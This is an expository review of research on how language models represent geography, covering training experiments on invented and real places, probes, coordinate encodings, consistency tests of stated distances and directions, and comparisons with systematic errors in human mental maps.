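Qin and colleagues' edits also made the model give answers that don't fit any single family tree. After one edit, the model still named Beth as Alice's daughter but named Daisy as Beth's mother. The geographic equivalent would be a model that gives the distance from Madrid to Paris as 470 km but the distance from Paris to Madrid as 1,050 km.

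## Training experiments on inferring unseen places and layouts

A model that gives the correct distance from Madrid to Paris may have calculated it from the two cities' positions or recalled it from its training data. Researchers cannot search everything in a large model's training data, so some train their own models on known spatial facts and test them on facts they left out. This lets them distinguish geographic recall, which is returning a fact from the training data, from spatial generalisation, which is correctly inferring something about places, or pairs of places, that the data left out. Held-out region tests of probes cannot make this distinction because they hide a region only from the probe, not from the model.

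### A layout from distances and directions

In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025), Xia, Chen and colleagues scattered 1,024 invented places over a square map 100 km wide. They wrote statements that gave the distance and compass bearing from one place to another, but no coordinates, and continued training the small open model Qwen2.5-0.5B on them. Each name was a single new token, so the model had no earlier associations with it and did not have to combine several tokens into a name.

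The researchers then asked about pairs of places that they had kept out of training in both directions. These are the average relative errors:

| Share of pairs used for training | Distance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.11% | 0.79% |
| 60% | 0.85% | 3.67% |
| 40% | 2.63% | 5.36% |

The model can't have recalled these answers, but every place had appeared in its training data, probably hundreds of times. If the statements covered all possible pairs, each place appeared with about 800 others in the first split and about 400 in the last. One exact distance and bearing fixes a place relative to another, so the data contained far more information than was needed to determine the layout. Ordinary text relates places to each other far less often and less exactly.

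Xia and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to say whether a place lay inside a circle or triangle defined by other places, something the statements had never mentioned. They left a quarter of the places out of this training. The model was right about those places 97.1% of the time for circles and 97.9% for triangles, about as often as for the rest. It could evidently reuse what it had learned about positions to answer a new kind of question.

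Probes on the last layer's activations also recovered the layout. On places left out of its training set, a small neural network probe had an average error of 1.18 km, compared with 39.19 km before the model learned the statements. A linear probe's average error was 4.99 km, with an R² of 0.97 for one axis and 0.99 for the other. The activations therefore encode the layout mostly linearly, with some distortion that the neural network probe can correct.

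The gap was much larger when the probes had to predict the distance between two places from their joined activations. The network was off by 0.85 km on average and the linear probe by 17.89 km (R² of 0.20). This second gap is weak evidence about the model, because distance is not a weighted sum of coordinates. Moving a place east brings it closer to some places and takes it farther from others, so even a linear regression on the true coordinates would do little better than guessing the average distance.

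Xia and colleagues also trained a version only on questions and answers, with the training loss calculated on the answers alone. Its errors were even smaller, at 0.003% for distance and 0.025% for direction, but the network probe's location estimates were now off by 23.10 km on average. The researchers conclude that a model doesn't strictly need a well-structured layout of individual places to answer such questions. That may be too strong, since they probed only the final layer. An earlier layer could hold the positions, or the model could work them out only after reading the second name.

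### New places on an existing map

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested whether a model can add new places to a map it has already formed. Park trained small transformers from scratch on seven kinds of geometric question about 5,075 real cities, which were identified by codes instead of names. The questions included distances, angles and whether two lines cross. In models trained on all seven kinds, the leading principal components of the activations looked like a world map, without any probe.

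Park then invented 100 cities in the middle of the Atlantic, called them Atlantis, and fine-tuned the model on questions that included them. The model could use the new cities in other tasks if it had learned about them from angle questions, but not if it had learned about them from distance questions. Training on distance questions together with another task generally gave worse results than training on the better of the two tasks alone.

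A linear probe trained on 4,000 of the original cities showed the same problem. Its errors on Atlantis were nearly ten times larger when the fine-tuning data included distances. A model that had Atlantis in its training data from the start placed it as accurately as any other city, so the mid-ocean location did not cause the errors. A model can therefore have a good map of the original cities and still store a new place outside that map.

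Chance also affects how well models generalize. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026), Yang and Park trained 278 models on the same kind of data, varying only the starting weights and the order of the examples. The final losses were all within a 5% band. They then fine-tuned each model to give the angle between two lines, using cities that were all in the Americas or all outside them, and tested it on mixtures of the two. Each model's best accuracy, counting answers within 10° as correct, ranged from 7% to 50% across the models.

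In another set of models, the original training data never related a city in the Americas to one elsewhere. These models formed two separate maps. Later training on the missing relations made the maps overlap without joining them into one, and accuracy stayed low on questions that paired a city in the Americas with one elsewhere.

Yang and Park also fed each city's true coordinates into the activations throughout training. Accuracy rose from 17% to 90%, but stayed at 17% when the coordinates were shuffled. The shuffled coordinates also gave every city a consistent label, so this is good evidence that a correct layout helps a model answer new spatial questions.

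### New names for known cities

Inferring real cities is a different task, because large language models already know a lot about them. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues replaced the names of five famous cities with codes, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between these cities and known cities at least 2,000 km away, adding random noise of up to 200 km to the distances. When they asked which city a code stood for, the model named the right one 56% of the time.

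No single training example identified the hidden city, so the model must have combined many of them with what it already knew. That knowledge could be a map or a set of remembered distances from Paris. The model's distance estimates were worse for cities within 2,000 km, though a map would handle near and far cities equally well. The researchers think the model had trouble producing distances outside the range it had trained on. A city's fame also strongly influenced the answers. When the hidden city was Ankara, the model answered Istanbul, even though the data included distances to nearby Turkish cities.

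In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the task with Gemma 3 12B. Adding one trained vector to the activations at the code name was enough to produce some of the same generalisation. They suggest that fine-tuning steers the model towards a concept it already has. If so, the model is matching a new name to a familiar city. That is easier than working out where an unfamiliar city is, and it would help to explain the mistake about Ankara.

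### Coordinates as tokens

Researchers can also give a model the coordinates directly, but ordinary text is an awkward format for them. The tokenizer splits a number like 34.062403 into several tokens of one or more digits, and the model has to learn from examples which strings represent nearby values. Latitudes of 33.999999 and 34.000001 are about 20 cm apart but share only their first digit, while 34.062403 and 84.062403 differ in one digit and are more than 5,500 km apart. *HF-SID* (2026) gives the example of 399 and 400, which differ by one but have different digits in all three positions.

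A geohash is a short code made by repeatedly halving the map, as Cui, Ren and colleagues explain in *ReaGeo* (2026). Each halving of longitude or latitude gives a 0 or a 1, and every five of these digits become one character. For a point in central London, just west of Greenwich, the first five are:

- western half of the world: 0
- northern half: 1
- east of 90° west: 1
- north of 45° north: 1
- east of 45° west: 1

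The result, 01111, is the character "g". Points with the same opening characters are in the same area, but neighbours on either side of a dividing line can have very different codes. The Greenwich meridian is one of these lines, so geohashes in east London begin with "u" instead of "g".

A continuous encoding avoids such breaks. Chu and colleagues used one that turns a location into 144 numbers with a fixed formula, so that nearby locations get similar numbers. A trained layer then converts these numbers into a vector the size of a token embedding, which the model receives instead of the written coordinates.

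### Withheld squares of Los Angeles and London

Chu and colleagues compared these formats using Airbnb listings. They used a separate language model to extract short phrases about location, such as how far the beach is, from the hosts' descriptions. This gave 226,250 location-phrase pairs for Los Angeles and 220,183 for London. They divided each city into a grid, withheld a random 20% of the squares, and fine-tuned three open models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B) on the rest. Each model had to describe a given location.

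The withheld squares were only about 0.5 km wide in Los Angeles and 1.2 km in London, and most of their neighbours stayed in the training set. The models therefore only had to fill small gaps, which is far easier than inferring the layout of an unseen continent.

For each location, the model wrote four descriptions, and the researchers compared them with the real ones using BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning. P is the average similarity of each generated description to its closest real one, R is the average similarity of each real description to its closest generated one, and the score is

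F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Averaged over the three models, the scores were:

| Location given as | Los Angeles, seen | Los Angeles, withheld | London, seen | London, withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text coordinates | 0.559 | 0.537 | 0.578 | 0.557 |
| Continuous encoding | 0.554 | 0.547 | 0.573 | 0.561 |
| Text and continuous encoding | 0.555 | 0.546 | 0.576 | 0.561 |
| Geohash | 0.553 | 0.538 | 0.573 | 0.540 |
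| Grid square | 0.539 | 0.491 | 0.559 | 0.518 |
| *Descriptions from the four nearest training locations* | – | 0.521 | – | 0.531 |
| *Random training description* | 0.441 | – | 0.466 | – |

Text coordinates gave the best recall on average, although another format scored higher in two of the six combinations of model and city. Chu and colleagues explain that an exact coordinate works as a unique label for a location. On withheld squares, the continuous encoding beat text in all six combinations. Grid squares did worst because their identifiers don't indicate which squares are neighbours, and the model had never seen the identifier of a withheld square.

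The advantage of the continuous encoding is small, between 0.002 and 0.020. Chu and colleagues fine-tuned each model only once per format, and Yang and Park's results show how much generalisation can vary between otherwise identical runs. Six results in the same direction are unlikely to be due to chance alone, but repeated runs would estimate the size of the effect better.

Every format except grid squares also beat copying descriptions from the four nearest training locations. Copying became much less accurate beyond about 200 metres, while the fine-tuned models' accuracy declined more slowly. This suggests that the models had learned broader patterns, but copying is a weak baseline because a copied phrase may name a café that no other host mentions, whereas a model can score well by writing what most hosts in the area would write. Selecting the most typical phrases from a few dozen nearby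 listings would be a stronger baseline.

In a second test, which didn't depend on the similarity of phrases, Chu and colleagues trained a separate model to find the location that a description refers to, and added generated descriptions to its training data. Descriptions generated from the continuous encoding raised the share of locations the model found within the top-ranked 1% of the city by 0.63 percentage points. Descriptions generated from text coordinates gave no significant improvement.

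The researchers also asked the fine-tuned versions of Gemma for the distance to Los Angeles International Airport from seven withheld locations. For a location 1.3 miles away, the version with continuous encodings answered 2.5 miles and the one with text coordinates answered 15. But over all seven, the grid version had the smallest average error, 4.7 miles, compared with 5.6 for the continuous encoding and 8.5 for text. The grid version's answers were all between 10.5 and 14 miles, close to the middle of the range. Seven locations are too few to show which version estimates distance best.

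Without fine-tuning, the three models scored between 0.405 and 0.439 in Los Angeles and between 0.416 and 0.501 in London. Most of these scores are below that of a random training description. Chu and colleagues take this as a sign that the original models contained little information about the two cities. But a random training description has the style of an Airbnb listing, and nothing directed the original models to imitate that style. Fine-tuning a model on Los Angeles and testing it on London would show how much of the improvement comes from style.

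### From fine-tuning to ordinary text

These experiments show that language models can infer spatial relations they never saw, given enough consistent data, but not that they do so when they learn from ordinary text, which rarely includes coordinates or exact bearings. Chu and colleagues' models receive the location as part of the input and learn what people write about it, whereas a model that reads "Lima" in a sentence has to supply the location itself.

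Withholding data from fine-tuning also doesn't remove it from a model's earlier training. For all three models, that training almost certainly included text about Santa Monica, so a good description of a withheld square there could reflect that text as well as new spatial learning from the listings. Using invented places avoids this problem, but the statements about them are much less natural than real text.

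In *Location-Aware Language Models via Secondary Embeddings*, Srinivasagan and Georges (2026) trained BERT on generated texts about German train journeys, with coordinates inserted after the names of 820 stations. The correlation between distances in the model's vectors and distances on the ground rose from 0.316 to 0.450. They report no results for stations left out of training, so the model may only have learned the coordinates it was given.

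Failure after fine-tuning is also hard to interpret. A large language model could have a good map of the towns it already knows but fail to fit a new one into it because of the fine-tuning task, as with Park's distance questions.

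## Distance, direction and coordinate answers tested for consistency

Researchers can question a model about places without access to its activations or control over its training data. Most such studies count correct answers, but a few test whether the answers agree with one another. Agreement is more direct evidence about whether the model has a map, because a model could also get many questions right by recalling separate facts.

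### What one set of points requires

A model's answers have metric consistency if all its stated distances and directions could hold for one set of points on the Earth. That imposes several requirements:

- A place is 0 km from itself.
- Madrid is as far from Paris as Paris is from Madrid.
- A detour is never shorter than the direct route, so d(A, C) ≤ d(A, B) + d(B, C). This is the triangle inequality.
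- The bearing from A to B and the bearing from B to A are opposite, after a correction for the Earth's curvature.
- All the distances together fit points on one sphere of the Earth's size.

The correction for bearings can be large. On a flat map, opposite bearings differ by exactly 180°. On a globe, the shortest route between two places (a great circle) usually crosses the meridians at a changing angle. The route from London to New York starts at 288°, roughly west-north-west, but the route back starts at 51°, roughly north-east. A test that expected 108° would treat two correct answers as a contradiction. The size of the correction, γ, follows from

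tan(γ/2) = tan(Δlon/2) · sin(mean latitude) / cos(Δlat/2)

which gives 57° for London and New York. It is zero for two places on the same meridian or on the equator.

Small violations of the triangle inequality can result from small errors in distance estimates, so a useful test has to measure how large the violations are as well as count them. Suppose B lies halfway between A and C, which are 1,000 km apart. A model that gives 475 km for each half and 1,050 km for the whole violates the inequality, although each answer is within 5% of the truth.

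### Four cities 1,000 km apart

A set of distances can pass every triangle test and still be impossible on the Earth. Suppose a model gives 1,000 km as the distance between every pair of four cities. The distances are symmetric, and every triangle inequality holds because 1,000 is less than 1,000 + 1,000, but no four points on the Earth are all 1,000 km from each other.

Three of the cities can form an equilateral triangle. Only two points on the globe are equally far from all three: the centre of the triangle, 577 km from each corner, and the point on the opposite side of the Earth, about 19,440 km from each. Neither is 1,000 km away, so the fourth city has no possible location.

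The general test converts each distance d into an angle at the Earth's centre and takes its cosine:

Gᵢⱼ = cos(dᵢⱼ / r)

If the cities lie on a sphere of radius r, each entry of this table is the dot product of the unit vectors pointing from the centre to two cities. In three-dimensional space, such a table has at most three nonzero eigenvalues, none of them negative. For the four cities, every entry off the diagonal is 0.9877, and the eigenvalues are 3.963 and 0.0123, the latter occurring three times. Since all four eigenvalues are nonzero, the points would need a fourth dimension.

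If all the off-diagonal entries equal c, the eigenvalues are 1 + 3c and three copies of 1 − c. Four different cities can fit only if 1 + 3c is zero, so c must be −1/3. This corresponds to a distance of about 12,200 km, with the cities forming a regular tetrahedron. A model's real answers contain errors and will never fit exactly, so a researcher would find the best-fitting points and report how far the stated distances are from the distances between those points.

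### Recall, calculation and tools

A model can give consistent answers without an internal map. Distances recalled from training text mostly agree with one another because they are measurements of the same planet. A model could also recall two cities' coordinates and use the haversine formula to calculate the distance between them. Distances calculated from any fixed list of coordinates pass all these tests, even if the coordinates are wrong. If the model has access to a mapping service, it needs neither the coordinates nor the formula, and any consistency comes from the service.

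Errors that agree with one another would be more informative. If a model that answers immediately, with no room to calculate, gives distances from Lima that would all be correct if Lima were 200 km further north, its answers probably depend on a single stored position. Davis's proposal about cities in the Atlantic relies on the same reasoning. Nobody appears to have run the full set of tests on a large model's stated distances, but several studies cover parts of it.

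### Contradictions about direction

The most direct test so far is by Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*. They asked 12 models whether one place was north-east, north-west, south-east or south-west of another, for every ordered pair of 20 American cities and of 51 states (presumably counting Washington, D.C.). Each answer gives both an east-west and a north-south relation between the two places. If a model puts A west of B, B west of C and C west of A, no map can satisfy all three relations.

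For each axis, the researchers put the places in an order that roughly fits the answers and counted the answers that contradict it. They divided this count by the number of pairs. A model that always answered "west" would contradict itself on every pair and score 100%. By a rough calculation, random answers would score about 81% for the cities and 89% for the states. These are some of the results, with east–west before north–south:

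| Model | Cities | States |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.9% / 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0% / 1.1% | 0.4% / 0.9% |
| o1-mini | 4.7% / 3.7% | 2.3% / 2.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 82.2% / 25.5% | 88.2% / 24.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 83.9% / 17.9% | 73.8% / 20.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 74.8% / 75.1% | 79.5% / 79.0% |

Lin and colleagues stress that no model was perfectly consistent across all their tasks. On American geography, though, the best models came very close, and a map of the states reconstructed from GPT-4o's answers resembled the real one.

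The small models did much worse on east–west directions than on north–south ones. The researchers attribute this to negative longitudes, since a model has to recognise that −91° is west of −82°. If they are right, these models were recalling coordinates and comparing numbers rather than using a spatial layout. The mistakes must also have been erratic, because a model that always reversed the comparison would describe a mirror image of the country without contradicting itself.

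The poor result for Qwen3-235B, the largest Qwen model in the study, probably has little to do with its knowledge of geography. When the researchers gave it the coordinates of 20 invented places, it still got 63% of the east–west relations wrong, which is worse than guessing. It may have misinterpreted the question, or the scoring may have recorded its answers incorrectly.

Radouane and colleagues tested smaller models with pairs of opposite questions about English electoral wards, such as whether one ward is east of another and whether it is west of it. Their consistency score is the share of pairs in which the model answers both questions correctly, so it also depends on accuracy. Guessing each answer independently would give 25%. Llama-3.1-8B scored 26% and Qwen3-8B scored 11%. Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.3% but answered 49% of the individual questions correctly, which is what would happen if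 it gave almost the same answer to every question.

Every model answered these yes/no questions more consistently when it wrote out its reasoning, with Qwen3-8B rising from 11% to 41%. Most models scored lower on multiple-choice questions when they wrote out their reasoning. The researchers call explicit reasoning largely ineffective, which is too broad a conclusion for the yes/no questions.

The same models were also inconsistent about how near a place must be to count as "close". The estimated cutoff for Llama-3.1-8B, based on its answers, was 17 km in yes/no questions and 43 km in multiple-choice questions. The second figure partly reflects the choices offered, since a ward 40 km away is the natural answer if the other two are farther away.

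A model that stores relations pair by pair would likely produce contradictions like these, and Qin and colleagues found this kind of storage for relations stated in a prompt. But a model could also contradict itself if it stored a good layout and retrieved information from it unreliably, so contradictions alone do not show how it stores geography.

### A map rebuilt from stated distances

Bhandari, Anastasopoulos and Pfoser (*Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?*, 2023) used multidimensional scaling, which Louwerse and Zwaan had applied to newspapers, to turn a model's answers into a map. They asked LLaMA-13B, a model from early 2023, for the distance between each pair of 93 American cities. To locate a city, they arranged all 93 points to fit the stated distances, then aligned the arrangement with the true positions of the other 92 cities.

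They repeated this with several other measures of how far apart the cities are. One was how often the model named a city when completing sentences such as "Albany, New York is near". The average errors were:

| Distances taken from | Whole country | Within one census division |
|---|---|---|
| True distances | 190 km | 57 km |
| The model's stated distances | 347 km | 177 km |
| Completions of "near" | 751 km | 329 km |
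| Co-occurrence counts in web text | 1,237 km | 426 km |
| Random distances | 1,440 km | 483 km |

The stated distances had a correlation of 0.92 with the true ones. Part of the 347 km error comes from the method, which gave an error of 190 km even with true distances. That error probably arises because the method fits a flat arrangement to latitudes and longitudes as if a degree of each had the same length.

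The map is good evidence that the stated distances reflect a spatial layout, but weak evidence that they are consistent with one another. Multidimensional scaling compromises between conflicting distances, so it can produce a reasonable map from answers that violate the triangle inequality. The scaling also started from the true positions of the 92 known cities, which could have steered it towards the right arrangement. Bhandari and colleagues did not report how much the stated distances differed from those on the finished map, which would have measured their consistency.

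They also asked for the coordinates of the 3,527 cities used in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* One prompt gave an average error of 386 km, which they compare with 2,612 km for a probe on Word2Vec. But with that prompt, LLaMA-13B gave usable coordinates for only 31% of the cities, presumably the ones it knew best. With three worked examples in the prompt, it answered for 99% of the cities, and the average error was at least 1,069 km.

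### Calculating from coordinates and recalling them

*GPSBench* goes further in separating calculation from recall. Truong, Lau and Qi (2026), in *GPSBench*, gave 14 models questions from a set of 57,800, covering 17 tasks, without access to tools. In nine tasks the prompt contains the coordinates, so the model needs only the right formula. The other eight depend on knowledge of places. The models could write out their calculations, although the researchers kept the built-in reasoning of some models to a minimum. These are some of the scores:

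| Task | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average of 14 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between two coordinates | 99.9% | 99.9% | 90.6% |
| Bearing between two coordinates | 99.9% | 99.2% | 77.6% |
| Point partway along a great circle | 71.4% | 52.1% | 16.1% |
| Area of a polygon | 43.4% | 53.9% | 11.0% |
| Direction between two named cities | 58.5% | 62.2% | 51.8% |

The best models can use the distance formula, but they do worse on tasks that take more steps. GPT-4.1 named the correct method for finding the area of an Australian polygon, but skipped the calculation and gave an answer 5.9 times too large. Some answers marked wrong were close. Points along a route had to be within 0.01° of the right answer, and GPT-4.1 failed one question because its midpoint for a 4,200 km route was about 8 km off.

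The task with named cities has four possible answers, north, south, east and west, so guessing would give 25%. The prompt contains no coordinates, so the task seems to test a mental map, but names like Sosnovka belong to several towns. The answer key may also be unreliable. In an example with coordinates, the listed direction from a point in East Africa to one in Portugal is west, but the initial bearing is 321°, which is closer to north. West is correct only if one compares differences in degrees, as on a flat map. This kind of problem could explain why GPT-5.1 calculated bearings almost perfectly but scored only 70.7% on directions between coordinates.

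Recall was much weaker when Truong and colleagues gave models coordinates and asked for the city. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, naming the exact city 23% of the time and the right country about 97%. Models often named a larger place nearby, such as the Nigerian state capital Akure instead of the town of Emure-Ekiti. The test is strict because a city covers an area, but the database represents it as a single point. Accuracy also varied between world regions.

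The researchers then moved the coordinates by random amounts, typically up to 1 km, and found that accuracy hardly changed. They conclude that the models understand coordinates and have not memorised them. The evidence for this is thin, because a shift of 1 km changes latitude by only about 0.009°, and a model that had memorised coordinates to one or two decimal places could still find the nearest match. Average accuracy was also only about 7%, so it had little room to fall.

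In a more convincing test, the researchers gave the models a city's name and latitude and asked for its longitude. One example was a San Diego at 10.33384° north, which is not the one in California. Even the best model came within 0.1° of the correct longitude only 12.4% of the time. The models have evidently not memorised the whole database, though they may well have memorised the coordinates of famous cities.

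Adding coordinates to a question shows how much accuracy a model loses when it has to recall them. On 22 questions about directions between cities, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 41% to 64% when the prompt gave both cities' coordinates. Without the coordinates, it made some errors that resembled human ones, such as placing Toronto north of Portland, Oregon. Fine-tuning can also improve geometric calculation while worsening answers that depend on recalled locations. After fine-tuning on the benchmark, Qwen3-30B improved by 26 points on polygon areas but fell from 42.5% to 22.9% on directions between named cities.

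The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any in these studies. GPT-5.1 was already nearly perfect at distances and bearings, so a newer model that is allowed to calculate should pass most consistency tests if it uses the same coordinates throughout. Testing whether a model has an internal map would require immediate answers, with no written calculation or tools.

### Directions along lakes and roads

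Some direction questions need no knowledge of real places. Cohn and Blackwell (2025), in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions, Revisited*, described someone moving along a lake, an island, a park or a road and asked models which direction something was in. On the east shore of a lake, for example, the water is to the west, but on the east shore of an island it is to the east. They generated 5,760 questions from six templates by varying the directions, the means of travel (from hiking to unicycling) and the grammatical person.

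o1 did best of the 28 models, with an accuracy of 92%. Guessing would give 12.5%, and the best model in the researchers' study a year earlier had reached 60%. Most mistakes involved directions such as north-west, and a model could confuse one direction with another more often than the reverse. Accuracy also varied with the grammatical person and the way of travelling, even though changing "walking" to "cycling" should make no difference.

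The template about a road was by far the hardest, and even o1 answered only 55% of the road questions correctly. Cohn and Blackwell concede that the template's wording could be better. GPT-4.5 got every road question wrong and every other question right, which leads Cohn and Blackwell to suspect that its training data included the benchmark. High scores on fixed templates therefore do not necessarily show that a model has a consistent grasp of directions.

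Real location descriptions combine directions with named places. The label on a fungus specimen from New Zealand, for instance, gives its location as about 10 km north of Lake Wanaka, 1 km north of Makarora and near Pipson Creek. Fernando, Ranathunga and colleagues (2025), in *Georeferencing complex relative locality descriptions with large language models*, fine-tuned a model to turn such labels into coordinates. On average across their datasets, it placed 65% of records within 10 km. In New York state, its best region, it placed 85% within 10 km and 67% within 1 km. This accuracy is useful for museums, but the fine-tuning data may have included other specimens from the same sites, so it is unclear how often the model had to work out a position from the stated distance and direction.

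### The same coordinates asked for 100 times

A model can also disagree with itself when the question stays the same. Abbasi, Weinberger and colleagues (2025), in *The World As Large Language Models See It*, asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash 100 times each for the coordinates of St Anne's Column, a monument in Innsbruck, Austria. Repetition separates a constant offset from random scatter, which combine as

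(typical error)² = (offset)² + (scatter)²

Gemini's answers were more consistent than GPT-4o's but slightly less accurate. GPT-4o's answers were on average 214 m too far north and 39 m too far east, with a scatter of 153 m north–south and 32 m east–west. Its typical error was 268 m. Gemini's scatter was under 20 m in both directions, but its answers were centred 316 m too far north, and its typical error was 317 m.

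Abbasi and colleagues suggest that famous landmarks north of the column pulled the estimates towards them. Gemini could equally have memorised one slightly wrong pair of coordinates. One monument is not enough to distinguish these explanations, but testing a few dozen could show whether the errors generally point towards more famous neighbours.

The researchers also asked which of Austria's nine states contained each of 840 points on a 10 km grid. GPT-4o was right for 81% of the points and Gemini for 86%. GPT-4o identified the state correctly for every point in Tyrol but for only 47% of those in neighbouring Salzburg. When asked for each point's elevation, both models captured the general shape of the Alps but tended to underestimate heights, by an average of 114 m for GPT-4o and 44 m for Gemini.

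### Land or water

An informal experiment in 2025 extended this method to the whole globe. The experimenter gave dozens of models a latitude and longitude and told them to answer only "Land" or "Water". Each point was a separate question, so a model could not see its earlier answers. Most of the maps had a point every 2°, or 16,200 in total. The shade of each point came from the probabilities p that the model gave to the two words:

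land score = p(Land) / [ p(Land) + p(Water) ]

For models that do not reveal these probabilities, the experimenter usually asked four times and used the share of each answer.

In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, the 500-million-parameter model answered "land" everywhere. The 7-billion-parameter model produced smooth blobs roughly where the Americas, Eurasia and Oceania are, and larger Qwen models separated Africa and South America. GPT-4.1 and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 produced recognisable coastlines. Size was not the only factor, since a version of Qwen trained further for programming did much worse than the original, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 did better than a newer Llama model with 109 billion parameters.

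Many models failed to separate Madagascar from Africa, and some left out Antarctica. One Qwen map contained a cross along the points where latitude and longitude are the same number. No geographic feature matches this cross, so the model must have been responding partly to the digits themselves.

Critics of the experiment pointed out that training data contain Wikipedia articles with coordinates and probably whole geographic databases. The experimenter replied that the exact question is unlikely to appear in those sources. A model that had only memorised places should also show spikes of land around cities, but the small models drew smooth continents.

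The smooth shapes are evidence against a lookup table, but not against memorisation in a looser sense. A model could learn which pairs of numbers tend to appear with places and extend this to similar pairs, which would also produce smooth shapes. Its rough map of coordinates need not be connected to place names. The test could also miss a good map of place names, just as a person who can sketch the continents may not know what lies at 20° south, 45° east.

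Comparing a model's errors across tasks would test whether it uses the same map for each. One of the Qwen models drew Australia much too large. If it uses that map to answer questions about cities, its stated distance from Perth to Sydney should also be too long.

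## Language model errors compared with distortions in human mental maps

People misremember maps in systematic ways, and language models make some of the same errors. GPT-4.1, for example, placed Toronto north of Portland, Oregon, a mistake psychologists recorded in people in the 1970s. These shared errors do not show that models store places much as people do, because other processes can produce them.

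### Reno and San Diego

Stevens and Coupe (1978), in *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations*, report three experiments on how people judge directions. In the best-known example, people in San Diego saw a circle with north marked at the top and drew a line towards Reno, Nevada. Most drew it to the north-east. Reno is actually north-west of San Diego, because the Californian coast slants so far east as it runs south that San Diego (117.2° west) lies east of Reno (119.8° west). Hirtle and Jonides (1985), in *Evidence of hierarchies in cognitive maps*, give another example from the same research, in which people typically judge Seattle to be south-west of Montreal, although it is north-west.

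Stevens and Coupe attribute these errors to hierarchical storage. In their model, people store the relation between two places only if both belong to the same larger unit, such as a state. For places in different states, they rely on the relation between the states. Because Nevada is east of California, they infer that Reno is east of San Diego. This system saves a lot of memory. With 50 states of 20 cities each, storing every pair of cities would take 499,500 relations, but storing only pairs within states and pairs of states would take 10,725.

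The bias also appeared on artificial maps that people learned in the laboratory, so reading alone cannot explain it. Hirtle and Jonides cite other evidence for a hierarchy. After deciding whether Ohio or California is farther west, people found it easier to answer the same question about Cleveland and San Francisco, but not about Indianapolis and Reno.

People's distance estimates also often lack metric consistency. In a 1979 experiment that Hirtle and Jonides describe, only 259 of 1,500 distance estimates were the same in both directions. They caution that the experiment had no baseline, so some of the asymmetry may be random error. Contradictory answers from a language model are therefore not a sign that it differs from people.

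### Aligned continents and upright coastlines

*Distortions in Memory for Maps* (Tversky, 1981) proposed two further mechanisms, both based on how people see shapes. In alignment, people group neighbouring shapes and remember them as more lined up than they are. For example, they remember Europe and the United States as level, though most of Europe is farther north. In rotation, people remember a shape's long axis as closer to the vertical or horizontal of the page than it is, so they remember a slanting coast as running north–south.

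Tversky gave Stanford students the same kind of circle and asked for the direction from one city to another. The critical pairs were ones where alignment or rotation would reverse the correct answer. To test alignment, at least 51 students judged each of eight pairs:

- 78% put Rome south of Philadelphia, although it is north.
- 64% put Monaco south of Chicago, although it is north.
- 80% put Santiago, Chile, west of New York, although it is east.
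- 86% put Lima west of Miami, although it is east.

The share was between 47% and 59% for the other four pairs. Students who drew an exactly horizontal or vertical line did not count as making the error. In another group, 65% chose a false map of the Americas, with the two continents more in line, over a true one.

The tests of rotation used the San Francisco Bay Area, where the coast and the bay run from north-west to south-east. Between 62% and 72% of students reversed east and west for each of four pairs of local cities. For example, most put Berkeley east of Palo Alto. *Rotation, orientation and cognitive mapping* (1994) predicted and found a similar rotation, of 15°, in judgments about Israeli cities.

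Both kinds of error also appeared on invented maps that 24 students had studied for one minute each. The errors were smaller when students sketched the whole map than when they judged one pair at a time, probably because each city in a sketch has to fit with all the others. In a related experiment with abstract shapes, warning people about the two distortions barely reduced them.

Rotation is a second possible explanation for the Reno error. If people remember the Californian coast as running north–south, they will place an inland city like Reno east of San Diego without reasoning about states. *How Do Regional Categories Affect the Potential for Rotation Distortion* (2013) concludes that regional categories take priority when both mechanisms could apply. That favours Stevens and Coupe's explanation, but a language model's error on this one pair could fit either explanation.

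### Fourteen city pairs

Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf (2024), in *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models*, put such questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B. They asked for the intercardinal direction (north-east, north-west, south-east or south-west) from one city to another, and told the model to give nothing else. They asked about each of 14 pairs ten times, resetting the model after every question. In seven of the pairs, they expected the positions of larger regions to mislead the model. These are the numbers of correct answers out of ten for those seven:

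| From – to | Correct answer | Usual wrong answer | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilmington – Philadelphia | North-east | North-west | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| San Diego – Reno | North-west | North-east | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Memphis – Milwaukee | North-east | North-west | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Tijuana – San Antonio | South-east | North-east | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Portland – Toronto | South-east | North-east | 0 | 0 | 0 |
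| Monaco – Chicago | South-west | North-west | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rome – Philadelphia | South-west | North-west | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On these pairs, GPT-4 was right 33% of the time, GPT-3.5 16% and Llama-2 7%. On the other seven pairs, all three were right 86% to 89% of the time. The paper gives overall scores of 55%, 47% and 45%, but these seem to come from dividing by 15 questions instead of 14. Its results for the individual questions give 59%, 51% and 48%.

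For all three pairs of American states, the usual wrong answer matches the relative position of the states. Most of Wisconsin is north-west of Tennessee, for instance, although Milwaukee is north-east of Memphis. But the models failed on different pairs. GPT-4 was always right about Memphis and Wilmington and usually wrong about Reno, while GPT-3.5 showed the opposite pattern. If the models generally inferred a city's direction from its state, they would have made errors on all three pairs.

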